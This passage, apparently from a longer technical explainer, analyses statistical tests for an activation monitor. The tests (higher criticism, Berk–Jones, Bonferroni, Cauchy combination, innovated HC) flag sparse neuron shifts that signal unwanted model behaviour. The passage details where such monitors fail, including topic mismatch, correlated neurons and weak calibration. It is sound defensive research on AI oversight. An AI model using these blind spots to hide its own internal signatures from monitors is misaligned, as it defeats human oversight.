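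For a score of 4.57, m^(1/6) is large enough only when m exceeds about 9,000. Skewness is the main source of error. If γ is the skewness of a neuron's activations, the true upper tail is roughly the normal one multiplied by

e^(−z³γ/(3√m))

This factor is about 0.53 for z = 4.57, m = 10,000 and γ = 2 (the skewness of an exponential distribution). Upward shifts in such a neuron are therefore harder to detect, and false alarms for downward shifts are nearly twice as common as they should be.

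The bootstrap removes this term. It draws m inputs from the batch with replacement, recomputes the t-statistic around the batch average, and repeats this many times to estimate the statistic's distribution. Delaigle and colleagues recommend at least 100/c repetitions for a cut-off c, which means 100,000 for a cut-off of 0.001 and 41 million for the Bonferroni cut-off. In their simulations of skewed, heavy-tailed data, with 10,000 components and 100 observations of each, HC behaved much as it would have with the true distribution when it used bootstrap p-values, but not when it used normal p-values.

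Their theorem allows every component to have its own distribution, which suits neurons. It assumes that the components are independent and their normal averages are known. A small batch also makes it harder to guarantee detection of the less rare signatures. With 100 inputs and 40 of 4,096 neurons shifted, their method provably works for shifts in T above 1.06, compared with 0.97 when the noise is exactly Gaussian.

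Small errors in p-values distort the count of p-values below a cut-off most when the cut-off is mild and the errors all go in the same direction. If each of n p-values has a true probability of falling below cut-off c that differs from c by a fraction δ, the expected count is off by about δ√(nc) standard deviations. With 4,096 neurons, a 10% error shifts the count by 1.4 standard deviations at a cut-off of 0.05, but only 0.2 at 0.001. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* accordingly leaves out the mild cut-offs when it derives the distribution of HC from t-statistics. For 4,096 neurons and 100 inputs, its condition excludes cut-offs above about 0.024.

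### Comparing neurons with one another

*Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (Stoepker, Castro and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that needs no reference set. The test is a version of HC for n streams of t observations each. It counts the streams with high averages and uses random shuffling to estimate how many to expect by chance. To find the p-value of the resulting score, it shuffles all nt observations across streams and times and recomputes the score on each shuffled set.

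If all the observations are independent and share one distribution under the global null, the false alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level, even with few data. Stoepker and colleagues prove that the test reaches the full detection boundary for a broad family of distributions, provided t grows faster than (log n)³. In simulations with 1,000 streams, the test performed almost as well as one that knew the true distribution, even when the streams were short. With 100 streams of four or six skewed observations, it had more power than a version that used normal p-values. With a single input (t = 1), the test has no power, because shuffling one value per stream leaves the set of values unchanged.

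Raw activations are distributed differently in different neurons. One neuron may average 0.40 on normal inputs and another −0.20, and one may be zero on 99% of tokens while another almost never is. If applied to raw activations, the test would detect that some neurons have higher averages than others, which is true of every harmless batch. Standardising each neuron's activations removes differences in average and spread, but not in skewness or tails. It is better to replace each activation with its rank p-value before running the test, since these p-values have the same distribution for all neurons.

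The assumption of independence still has to be addressed. Stoepker and colleagues applied their test to daily COVID-19 diagnoses in 355 Dutch municipalities, using overlapping five-day windows. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 113 of 146 windows on the raw figures, but in only 43 after they fitted a simple model of the national level and the dependence between consecutive days.

### When the reference set no longer matches

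All the methods that use a reference set assume that harmless inputs in deployment resemble those in the set. Small departures from this assumption can cause many false alarms. If harmless activations spread 10% more widely than the reference activations, about 70 of 4,096 one-sided p-values fall below 0.01 instead of 41. This excess of 4.6 standard deviations is enough to make HC⁺ and BJ raise an alarm on most inputs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. Re-standardising the scores on each input, as Donoho and Jin did across genes, can correct a change that affects the whole layer, but it would also hide a signature that affects most of the layer.

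A change that affects only some neurons is harder to correct, and a change of topic can have this effect. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. In larger models these neurons respond more selectively and increasingly specialise in areas such as code and mathematics. Their activations could be used to identify text from a code domain almost as accurately as the true labels.

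Other measurements suggest similar effects for language and format. *CRANE* (2026) scores how relevant each neuron is to a model's output and argues that the neurons a language depends on tend to have heavier-tailed scores when the model processes that language. In *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, Viswanathan and Park (2025) studied whole layers of GPT-2 and Pythia and found that general text, mathematical prompts and prompts with shuffled tokens each had a different statistical profile.

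Suppose the reference set contains no code, and a request for code shifts 40 specialised neurons upwards by 3 standard deviations. This shift follows the same mixture model as the signature that BJ detects at least 70% of the time at a false alarm rate of one in a million. If 1% of requests involve code, the monitor will raise at least 7,000 false alarms per million requests instead of one. No test that uses only the p-values can tell harmless code requests from unwanted behaviour, because both produce the same distribution of p-values.

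The builders could keep a separate reference set for each topic, language and prompt format, but each set would need enough inputs, and the monitor would have to use the right one. Alternatively, they could mix some code into a single reference set. High values in a code neuron would then be less surprising, but an unwanted shift in that neuron would be easier to miss when the request didn't involve code.

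Mixing doesn't fully solve the original problem either. Suppose code makes up 5% of both the reference set and the traffic, and 100 neurons are high only on code. Each neuron's p-value is uniform over the traffic as a whole, but on a code request all 100 of these neurons have p-values below 0.05. The number of p-values below 0.05 is then 6.8 standard deviations too high.

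## What happens to false alarms when neurons are correlated?

Neurons in the same layer compute their activations from the same list of numbers, so their activations tend to rise and fall together even on harmless inputs. Each neuron's p-value stays valid under this correlation, but the number of small p-values varies by a different amount from one harmless input to the next. HC and BJ assess that number using the variation expected from independent neurons, and the thresholds given so far also assume independence.

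### How correlation inflates the variation

Let N be the number of p-values at or below a cut-off t. Each neuron adds 1 to N if its p-value is that small and 0 otherwise. This indicator averages t on normal inputs, so N averages nt whether or not the neurons are correlated. Its variance also depends on how the indicators move together:

Var(N) = n t(1 − t) · (1 + (n − 1)c)

where c is the average correlation between the indicators of two neurons. Since n − 1 multiplies c, a very small correlation can have a large effect.

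With 4,096 neurons, a cut-off of 0.01 and c = 0.01, the expected count is 41. If the neurons were independent, the standard deviation would be 6.4. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 4,095 × 0.01, or about 42, which multiplies the standard deviation by about 6.5 and raises it to about 41. A count of 82 is therefore about one standard deviation above the expected count, rather than the six calculated by assuming independence.

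For normally distributed scores, c = 0.01 at this cut-off corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between the scores of every pair of neurons. A shared factor, such as prompt length, would produce this correlation if it accounted for a tenth of the variance in each neuron's score. When the factor is at its average, about 29 p-values fall below 0.01. When it is one standard deviation above average, about 70 do, and at two standard deviations, about 150 do. For roughly 12% of harmless inputs, at least 82 p-values would fall below 0.01.

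The next table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of scores and one-sided p-values.

| Cut-off | Expected count | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if correlated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 32 | 518 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 205 | 14 | 143 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 6.4 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.5 |

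The inflation is worst at mild cut-offs. Two weakly correlated neurons are often slightly high together but seldom extremely high together, so their indicators become nearly independent as the cut-off gets stricter.

In a real layer, some pairs of neurons will be positively correlated and others negatively, and their effects on the spread of the false-alarm count only partly cancel. If half the pairs had a correlation of 0.1 and half −0.1, the standard deviation at the 0.01 cut-off would still be about 19 for one-sided p-values. For two-sided p-values it would be about 23, the same as if all the correlations were 0.1, because a two-sided test counts very low activations as well as very high ones.

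### Which tests keep their false alarm rate?

The Bonferroni test still keeps its false alarm rate at or below the nominal rate when neurons are correlated, because its guarantee doesn't rely on independence. Hemerik points out that under strong positive dependence the smallest p-value tends to be larger than it would be under independence, so the test raises fewer false alarms than the nominal rate allows. With a nominal rate of 1% and 4,096 normal scores, the actual rate is about 0.4% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.02% if the correlation is 0.9.

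HC and BJ do not keep their nominal false-alarm rate if their thresholds were set for independent neurons. By the same kind of calculation, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of neurons makes HC⁺ and BJ raise an alarm on about 40% of harmless inputs, instead of the nominal 1%. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives more than 20%. Both tests search up to the middle of the sorted list, where the inflation is greatest. If all the neurons were perfectly correlated, HC⁺ would raise an alarm whenever their shared p-value was below about 0.47.

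Hemerik also compares some other ways to combine p-values. Fisher's method tends to raise too many false alarms when p-values are positively dependent. The Simes test, which raises an alarm whenever the Benjamini–Hochberg method would select at least one neuron, is usually valid in practice, and a form of dependence that makes it invalid is hard to construct. But it needs too large an excess of small p-values to replace HC or BJ for faint signatures.

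### Ranking the whole statistic among clean inputs

The simplest repair keeps the test and replaces its threshold with one measured on harmless inputs.

1. Set aside M clean inputs that played no part in computing the neurons' p-values. These form the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute all 4,096 p-values and combine them into one number, such as the BJ score.
3. Compute the same number for the new input.
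4. Convert the new number into a p-value by ranking it among the calibration numbers, as for a single neuron's activation. Raise an alarm if the p-value is no larger than the chosen false alarm rate.

This p-value is valid for the whole test if a harmless new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Hemerik proves a general version of this result for any test statistic. Correlation between neurons doesn't affect the p-value's validity, because each calibration input keeps its 4,096 activations together, so correlations affect its score in the same way as they affect the new input's score. Skewed activations and inaccurate p-values for individual neurons don't affect validity either.

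The calibration set must be separate from the reference set. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) therefore assumes that the function scoring each input is produced independently of both the calibration data and the test data.

Simulating each neuron's p-value separately would not account for correlation between neurons. In *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, Wang, Neill and Chen (2022) found that when searching for connected groups of nodes with unusually many small p-values, the best BJ score can be very high even on clean data, because there are so many groups to choose from. They corrected for this by redrawing every p-value uniformly at random 200 times and repeating the search. This accounts for the size of the search, but it treats the p-values as independent.

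With M calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so a false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 inputs, a rate of one in 10,000 requires 9,999, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999. The Bonferroni test with rank p-values needs about 410,000 reference inputs even for a rate of 1%. A monitor can also calibrate the largest standardised score in this way, which removes the Bonferroni test's excess conservatism.

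The threshold is unreliable when it is set from the minimum number of calibration inputs. For a target false alarm rate of one in 10,000, that minimum is 9,999, and the threshold is the highest calibration score. The actual rate is then more than three times the target for 5% of possible calibration sets. With 99,999 inputs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the actual rate usually differs from the target by no more than about a third.

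The calibration inputs must also be the right unit. Tokens from one conversation resemble one another, so 10,000 tokens from 20 conversations are not exchangeable with a token from a new conversation. A monitor that checks every token could instead rank conversations by their highest token score.

The calibrated test, like a single neuron's p-value, is valid for the traffic as a whole but not for each topic. If requests for code make up 5% of the traffic and cause all the false alarms, an overall false alarm rate of 1% means that one in five harmless requests for code triggers an alarm.

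### Why a correct threshold does not restore the power

Calibration raises the threshold until harmless inputs rarely reach it, but then faint signatures rarely reach it either. The next table shows how much this can reduce the power to detect a signature that shifts 40 of 4,096 neurons by 3, at a true false alarm rate of 1%. The figures are approximate calculations for normal scores that are either independent or share a single common factor that gives every pair a correlation of 0.1.

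| Test, with a correct threshold | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 91% | 80% |
| Number of p-values below 0.001 | over 99% | 25% |
| BJ | about 99% or more | about 1% |

BJ does so badly because about 1% of harmless inputs have a shared factor high enough to push half of all p-values below 0.23. To keep these inputs from raising false alarms, BJ's threshold has to rise from 3.57 to about 37 on the √(2·LR) scale. Shifting forty neurons changes the statistic very little by comparison. Weak correlation barely affects the largest score because it has little influence on extreme values.

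This reverses the earlier ranking of the tests, in which BJ was the safest default for independent neurons. Searching only strict cut-offs would avoid the worst of the problem, but even the count at the 0.001 cut-off loses most of its power.

Correlation hurts counts more when the false alarm rate is stricter. At a rate of one in a million, the count of p-values below 0.001 has to reach 18 if the neurons are independent and about 190 if they share the common factor. A signature of 40 neurons can't supply that many. The largest score still detects the signature about 3% of the time, the same as with independent neurons.

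In a simple case, a single factor affects every neuron equally, and a monitor could estimate and subtract it. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise*, note that standard HC uses only the separate p-values and ignores correlations between coordinates. Whitening, which uses the correlations to remove shared noise, can recover some of the lost power and sometimes more.

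### Putting the correlation into the test

Geneticists face a similar problem when they test whether any of the variants in a gene are linked to a disease, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Barnett, Mukherjee and Lin developed generalised higher criticism for this purpose in 2017. *An Omnibus Test for Detecting Multiple Phenotype Associations* gives its formula, which for n scores is

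GHC = max over t of (S(t) − 2nΦ̄(t)) / √Var(S(t))

Here S(t) is the number of scores whose absolute value is at least t, and Φ̄(t) is the chance that a standard normal score exceeds t. The numerator is the same excess as in ordinary HC. The denominator is the standard deviation of S(t) when scores are correlated, so a cut-off where S(t) varies widely on harmless inputs gets less weight.

Sun and Lin (2017), in *Set-Based Tests for Genetic Association Using the Generalized Berk-Jones Statistic*, derive a variance formula that also covers shifted scores. When no scores have shifted, it reduces to

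Var(S(t)) = nπ(1 − π) + 4n(n − 1) φ(t)² · Σ (a_r / r!) H_{r−1}(t)²

with π = 2Φ̄(t). The sum runs over even r, a_r is the average r-th power of the correlation over all pairs, and H denotes the Hermite polynomials, a standard sequence that begins 1, t, t² − 1. Sun and Lin found that the first ten terms of their series are accurate enough. Only even powers appear, so negative correlations inflate the variance as much as positive ones do. When correlations are weak, the variance depends almost entirely on the average squared correlation, a₂.

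If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1, the standard deviation of the count at the 0.01 cut-off is about 23. A count of 82 then scores 1.8 in GHC, compared with 6.4 in ordinary HC.

The monitor has to estimate these correlations from clean inputs, and 4,096 neurons form about 8.4 million pairs. With 1,000 clean inputs, the estimated correlation between two independent neurons has a standard error of about 0.03, so its square averages 0.001 instead of 0. This error alone inflates the estimated standard deviation at the 0.01 cut-off by nearly 50%. Subtracting 0.001 from the average squared correlation removes most of the bias.

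Sun and Lin's own test, generalised Berk–Jones (GBJ), builds the correlation into a likelihood ratio, which it computes for each rank j up to n/2.

1. Use the j-th largest score, ignoring signs, as the cut-off t. Continue only if more scores lie beyond t than chance predicts.
2. Find the shift that would make j the expected count if every score had moved by that amount.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the count with no shift and with that shift, using the estimated correlations in both cases.
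4. Approximate each distribution by an extended beta-binomial, which is like a binomial but can have a larger or smaller variance.
5. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a count of exactly j.

GBJ is the largest of these values. The variance of the extended beta-binomial is

nλ(1 − λ) · (1 + (n − 1)γ/(1 + γ))

where λ is the expected fraction of scores beyond the cut-off. The quantity γ/(1 + γ) plays the same role as c in the formula for Var(N). When γ is zero, the distribution is binomial and GBJ reduces to ordinary BJ.

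To find the p-value, Sun and Lin convert the observed GBJ score into a limit for each rank and calculate the chance that correlated normal scores cross any of the limits. An exact calculation is infeasible beyond about ten scores, so their method moves through the limits one at a time and assumes that each count depends only on the previous one. The same procedure gives p-values for HC, GHC and BJ.

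In 20 million simulations per setting, eight highly correlated variants had an actual false alarm rate of 0.85% at a nominal rate of 1%, and 1.1 in 100,000 at a nominal rate of one in 100,000. For more than 500 regions the size of known genes, the actual rate was 1.5 in 100,000 at the same nominal rate of one in 100,000. The approximation is good, but at this level, the strictest tested, the false alarm rate in those regions was about 50% higher than the nominal rate.

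Their power simulations also support the pattern in the table above. They used 100 variants, with one to ten linked to the outcome, and a false alarm rate of 1%. When the unlinked variants were independent, GBJ overtook GHC and the smallest p-value as the number of linked variants grew. When the linked variants were correlated with one another at 0.3, and half of the unlinked ones were too, GHC and the smallest p-value were best over a wider range. Ordinary BJ can do even worse than GBJ. With 75% of the variants correlated at 0.3, BJ required the largest scores to have p-values several orders of magnitude smaller than the other tests did, even after Sun and Lin corrected its threshold.

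Researchers have since applied GBJ to gene activity, which is closer to neuron activations than inherited variants are. *Gene set analysis for time-to-event outcome* mentions a study that used GBJ to find groups of genes whose activity is associated with breast tumour grade.

A layer of 4,096 neurons is far larger than the sets these methods were designed for. Liu and Xie (2018) say in *Cauchy combination test* that the p-value calculation for GHC becomes very slow with more than about 100 scores and is inaccurate for extremely small p-values. Speed matters less for a monitor, which has one correlation matrix per layer, than for a geneticist, who has a different one for each of tens of thousands of genes. But both methods assume that scores are normally distributed, and many neurons' scores are not.

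A designer could avoid that assumption by combining the generalised tests with calibration on three sets of clean inputs. The first set would be used to compute the p-values. The second would be used to measure how much the number of small p-values varies at each cut-off. The test statistic would be the largest excess over the expected number, after dividing the excess at each cut-off by this measured spread. The third set would be used to choose the threshold for an alarm. The false alarm rate would then be valid for any kind of correlation, and variation at the mild cut-offs would no longer hide an excess at the strict ones.

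### Adding p-values on a heavy-tailed scale

Liu and Xie take a different approach. Instead of estimating the correlation, they combine the p-values in a way that makes it matter less. The Cauchy combination test converts each p-value into a number and averages the results:

T = (1/n) Σ tan((0.5 − p_i)π)

p-value of the test = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

If p_i is uniform, its term follows the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The average of the terms has the same distribution if the p-values are independent. It also does if the p-values are all identical, because the average then equals each term. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) describes independent and identical p-values as the two extreme cases in which the test is exactly calibrated.

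For correlations in between, the test relies on the heavy tails. A very large T nearly always comes from one enormous term, so the correlations among the other terms make little difference. Liu and Xie prove that for a fixed number of p-values, the ratio of the actual to the nominal false alarm rate approaches 1 as the nominal rate approaches zero. This holds for any correlations between the scores, as long as each pair follows a bivariate normal distribution.

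That theorem doesn't give the false alarm rate at which the approximation becomes good for 4,096 neurons. A second theorem lets the number of p-values grow, but more slowly than √t, where t is the threshold for T. At a false alarm rate α the threshold is about 1/(πα), so √t exceeds 4,096 only for rates below about two in 100 million. The theorem also requires the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix to stay bounded. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, this eigenvalue is about 410 for 4,096 neurons and grows as more are added.

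Later papers disagree about how much the test can be trusted. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021) replaces pairwise normality with a weaker condition, which mainly requires that two p-values are very rarely tiny at the same time. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) points out that tests of this kind do not control false alarms under arbitrary dependence, even in the limit. In its simulations, false alarms stayed under control at correlations up to 0.99, but with only five heavy-tailed test statistics, far fewer than 4,096. *Evaluating the Cauchy combination test for count data* (Alsulami and Liverani, 2025) found in simulations that the false alarm rate depends on the number of tests combined and on the type of dependence.

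*Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) raises the concern that an approximation error can be small in absolute terms but large compared with the target false alarm rate. This applies to any monitor with a strict target. An error of 0.0001 hardly matters when the target is 1%, but it is 100 times a target of one in a million.

Neurons may well break the condition on tiny p-values. Two neurons that both respond only to code, or that both produce massive activations on the same token, reach their extreme values together, however strict the cut-off is. By contrast, two normally distributed scores become nearly independent far enough out in the tail, even with a correlation of 0.9.

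The other objection is that the Cauchy test may have little more power than Bonferroni. For small p, tan((0.5 − p)π) is approximately 1/(πp), so a single p-value raises T to the threshold when it is about α/n, which is the Bonferroni cut-off. According to *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025), the Cauchy test and its relatives have been proven valid mainly when p-values are nearly independent in the tail, and in that case they are equivalent to Bonferroni in the limit. Corrections that make them valid under any dependence are often very conservative.

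With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on independent neurons, HC⁺ and BJ both raise an alarm on the invented list of 4,096 p-values, but the Cauchy test does not. The twenty smallest p-values add about 4.3 to the Cauchy statistic T, and those close to 1 subtract a little more than 1. The total is about 3, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.1.

The Cauchy test can also miss a signal because a p-value very close to 1 can cancel one very close to 0. Chen (2022), in *Robust tests for combining p-values under arbitrary dependency structures*, found conditions in which the smallest p-value gives a much more powerful test, and others in which the Cauchy test has no power. A newer version, the half-Cauchy test, removes the negative half of the distribution to prevent this cancellation. A monitor can use the Cauchy test as a fast alternative to Bonferroni, but not as a replacement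 for a test that can find several dozen faint shifts.

### When correlation fades with distance

Under some kinds of dependence, HC needs no correction when n is large enough. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* proves that HC can have the same limiting distribution as it does for independent scores. This result requires the normal scores to form an ordered sequence with the same statistical behaviour throughout. Dependence between scores must also fade quickly with distance along the sequence, and each score's correlations with all the others must have a finite sum.

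The proof relies on correlation mattering less at stricter cut-offs, as the first table in this section shows. It limits the search to cut-offs between (log n)^c/n and 1/(log n)^d, where the effect of correlation disappears as n grows. The theorem requires c > 8 and d ≥ 1.5. For n = 4,096, the lower end would be above 5,000, but a cut-off can't exceed 1. The range is empty until n reaches about 300 trillion, so the theorem gives no threshold for a real layer.

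Neurons also lack the order that the theorem needs. Neuron 17 is no closer to neuron 18 than to neuron 3,000, and an engineer can renumber the neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with their weights, without changing what the model computes. Hall and Jin note that HC doesn't depend on the order either, so any order that meets the theorem's conditions would do. The engineer could try placing correlated neurons next to one another. But if a shared factor gives every pair a correlation of 0.1, each neuron's correlations add up to about 410 in any order, and the sum grows with the layer's size. Sequences measured over time or along a chromosome fit the theorem much better.

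### Many inputs that share one calibration set

Correlation between neurons affects the test on a single input. The results for different inputs are also dependent, because the monitor ranks them all against the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every later input looks more unusual than it is.

Statisticians call p-values from such rankings "conformal p-values". Song and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Bates and colleagues with introducing them for outlier detection and combining them with methods that control the false discovery rate.

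The variance formula for neurons also applies to inputs. If two harmless inputs are ranked against the same M calibration inputs, the correlation between their alarms is 1/(M + 2). Suppose a monitor with 9,999 calibration inputs and a false alarm rate of 1% checks a million harmless inputs a month, and that these inputs are otherwise independent. It raises 10,000 false alarms a month on average. The standard deviation would be about 100 if the p-values were independent, but it is about 1,000 because they share a calibration set. A month with 12,000 alarms would therefore be weak evidence that anything had changed, since it is only about 2 standard deviations above the average, rather than the 20 that independence would imply.

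Collecting more clean inputs for calibration reduces this dependence but doesn't change the correlation between neurons. Dependence through the calibration set is also easier to handle, because its exact form is known. Song and colleagues use the fact that if the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the joint distribution of their ranks doesn't depend on the model, the data or the scoring function. A computer can reproduce this distribution by drawing independent uniform random numbers in place of the scores and ranking the simulated test inputs among the simulated calibration inputs.

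They use these simulations to set an upper limit on how many harmless inputs are likely to fall below each cut-off. HC's formula, applied here across inputs instead of neurons, determines how this limit varies from one cut-off to the next. They also try a truncated version of HC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest excess without standardising it.

The result is an upper bound on the share of alarms that are false. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the bound holds at all cut-offs at once. A team reviewing flagged conversations could therefore choose a cut-off after seeing the results, based on how many conversations it has time to read, and the bound would still be valid. In experiments on drug screening, the bounds were consistently above the true share of false selections and tighter than earlier bounds.

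## Can correlation between neurons make detection easier?

Correlation between neurons can make detection easier if a test accounts for it, because shared noise is partly predictable. If related neurons are all more active than usual on an input, a given neuron is likely to be more active too. A monitor can subtract this predicted increase. What remains varies less than the original activation, so a shift stands out more clearly. If a test ignores correlation, the shared noise raises false alarms and hides faint signatures.

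Hall and Jin argue that a few randomly scattered shifts are hardest to detect when the noise is independent. The results in this section are theorems, calculations and simulations, mostly for normally distributed scores, and none are measurements on a network.

### Two neurons with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose two neurons' normal scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best prediction of the first score is 0.9 times the second. The prediction error has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so its standard deviation is 0.44. If only the first neuron's score shifts, by μ, the prediction doesn't change, so the error also shifts by μ. Measured in its own standard deviations, the error shifts by μ/0.44, or about 2.3μ.

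If both neurons shift by μ, the prediction rises by 0.9μ, so subtracting it leaves only 0.1μ of the shift. Averaging the two scores works better, but the average is almost as noisy as either score alone because the scores are so strongly correlated.

A single formula covers both cases. Let δ be the list of shifts and Σ the correlation matrix. The strength of the evidence, for a monitor that knows which pattern to look for, is

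evidence = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

This is the square of the shift, in standard deviations, that the best weighted sum of the scores would show.

| What shifts | Evidence if independent | Evidence at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, by μ | μ² | 5.3μ² |
| Both, in the same direction | 2μ² | 1.05μ² |
| Both, in opposite directions | 2μ² | 20μ² |

When two neurons rise and fall together on normal inputs, their sum varies a lot and their difference hardly varies. If a signature also shifts them together, the pair carries about half the evidence of two independent neurons. Correlation therefore helps only when the signature changes the difference between them.

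### Why scattered shifts benefit

Hall and Jin place a small number of shifts at random, so their signatures nearly always break the pattern of correlation between neurons. If ten of 4,096 neurons shift, the few neurons most closely correlated with any one of them have almost certainly not shifted, as in the first row of the table.

They give two informal reasons why independence is the worst case. First, the total uncertainty in normal noise depends on the determinant of its correlation matrix, which is largest when the scores are independent. For the pair above, correlation lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.19. Second, a linear transformation called whitening can make correlated noise uncorrelated. After whitening, the noise is the same as for independent neurons, but each isolated shift is at least as large as before.

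### Innovated higher criticism

Hall and Jin turn this second argument into a test called innovated higher criticism. For scores in a fixed order, it works as follows.

1. **Whiten.** From each score, subtract its best prediction from the scores before it, and divide by the standard deviation of the prediction error.
2. **Combine neighbouring coordinates.** A shifted neuron also disturbs the predictions for the neurons after it, which leaves a trail of echoes. For each position, add up the whitened scores over the next b positions, weighted by the size of the echoes that a shift there would cause.
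3. **Apply higher criticism** to the combined scores. Nearby sums overlap and are correlated again, so divide the result by √(2b − 1).

Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.4 with its two neighbours and none with the rest. Whitening turns a single shift of 1 into a sequence that begins 1.12, −0.56, 0.28, −0.14. Combining these terms gives a shift of 1.29. Combining more terms, by making b larger, captures more of the signal but makes the sums more correlated. Hall and Jin suggest setting b to about log n, which is eight for 4,096 neurons.

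The gain depends on the diagonal of Σ⁻¹. For a given neuron, the diagonal entry d equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its normal variance that all the other neurons together can predict. If d is the same for nearly all neurons, the detection boundary falls from ρ*(β) to

r = ρ*(β) / d

The shift needed therefore falls by a factor of √d. In the example, d is 1.67, and the boundary for ten neurons among 4,096 drops from 1.9 to 1.5. If d differs between neurons, its largest limiting value gives a boundary below which every test fails, and its smallest gives a boundary above which innovated HC succeeds. The theorem does not establish whether detection is possible between the two.

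Hall and Jin prove that every test fails below the lower line by first removing a little noise, so that the remaining noise has a simpler structure. They then show that detection fails even in this easier problem.

The theorem requires the correlations to be known exactly, and the correlation between two scores to fall faster than one over their distance in the list. Its alarm threshold, (log n)², is also far too high in practice. For 1,000 scores it is about 48, but in Hall and Jin's simulations a threshold below 0.9 was enough for a 10% false alarm rate. Hall and Jin also don't give a limiting distribution for the statistic, as *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* points out, so a designer would have to set the threshold by simulation or on clean inputs.

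Their simulations show a clear benefit. In one experiment, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.4 and about √n scores were shifted. The table gives the sum of the false alarm and miss rates for each test at its best threshold.

| Number of scores | Standard HC | Whitening, then HC | Innovated HC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.201 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.144 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 2,500 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.002 |

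Even when noise is strongly correlated over long distances, subtracting scores from one another can help detection considerably. *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008) reports that standard higher criticism can still work with a suitable threshold, but may compare poorly with detectors that use differences between scores. Hall and Jin later found the detection boundary for one such case by subtracting neighbouring scores before applying their method.

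Their theory also covers shifts that come in clusters, where correlation can make detection harder. By their formula, with the same neighbour correlation of 0.4, two adjacent neurons that shift in the same direction provide 1.67 times as much evidence as one independent neuron, while two independent neurons would provide twice as much. If the adjacent neurons shift in opposite directions, they provide five times as much.

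### When every pair is equally correlated

Neurons have no natural order, so correlation that fades with distance is a poor description of a layer. Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, study a case that needs no order, in which every pair of scores has the same correlation γ. Each score is then a mixture of one shared random factor and independent noise:

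X_i = θ_i + √γ · W + √(1 − γ) · Z_i

Here θ_i is the neuron's shift, W is the shared factor and Z_i is the neuron's own noise. Kotekal and Gao work out how large the total squared signal, Σθ_i², must be for some test to detect every signature with at most k shifted neurons. When k is below √n, the answer is a constant times

(1 − γ) · k · log(1 + n/k²)

If the neurons are independent, the formula is the same without the factor 1 − γ. A correlation of 0.5 halves the squared signal needed to detect a sparse signature, so the required shift is 29% smaller. Unlike the detection boundary, this result holds for every n, but only up to constant factors.

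The monitor subtracts the average of all the scores from each one, which removes the shared factor, and then divides the result by √(1 − γ). Subtracting the average makes the scores slightly dependent, so Kotekal and Gao add the same small random number to every score to make the noise exactly independent again.

Subtracting the average and rescaling restores the power that BJ lost in the previous section, where a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs cut its power against 40 neurons shifted by 3 from about 99% to about 1%. Subtracting the average lowers each shift by 0.03, and rescaling raises it to 3.13. BJ then has slightly more power than with independent neurons. The earlier loss came from using unadjusted scores rather than from a limit on what a test can detect.

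Kotekal and Gao summarise their results by saying that strong correlation is a blessing, moderate correlation a curse and weak correlation irrelevant. The curse applies only to dense signals. To see why, suppose a fraction ε of the neurons shift by μ in the same direction. Unless the correlation is very weak, the evidence is approximately

kμ² · (1 − ε) / (1 − γ)

compared with kμ² under independence. Subtracting the average removes a fraction ε of each shift, while removing the shared noise amplifies what is left. Correlation helps if γ is greater than ε. For 40 neurons among 4,096, any correlation above about 0.01 is enough. If 90% of the neurons shift, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the evidence to a fifth, because a shift in nearly every neuron looks just like an ordinary rise in the shared factor.

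"Weak" means a correlation of up to about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,096 neurons. At that level, the required signal has the same order of magnitude as under independence, however many neurons shift. Kotekal and Gao ignore constant factors in these comparisons, so they don't count a correlation of 0.5 as a blessing for sparse signatures, even though it halves the required squared signal, which would help a designer.

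### When correlated neurons form groups

A layer is more likely to have many shared factors than just one. Kotekal and Gao also divide the scores into R equally sized groups, with correlation γ within each group and none between groups. Each neuron's group is known, so the monitor can subtract each group's average from the scores in that group.

With 4,096 neurons in 64 groups of 64, the formula above still holds for signatures of up to 16 neurons, a quarter of a group. Even if all 16 were in the same group, we could still estimate the shared factor from the other 48.

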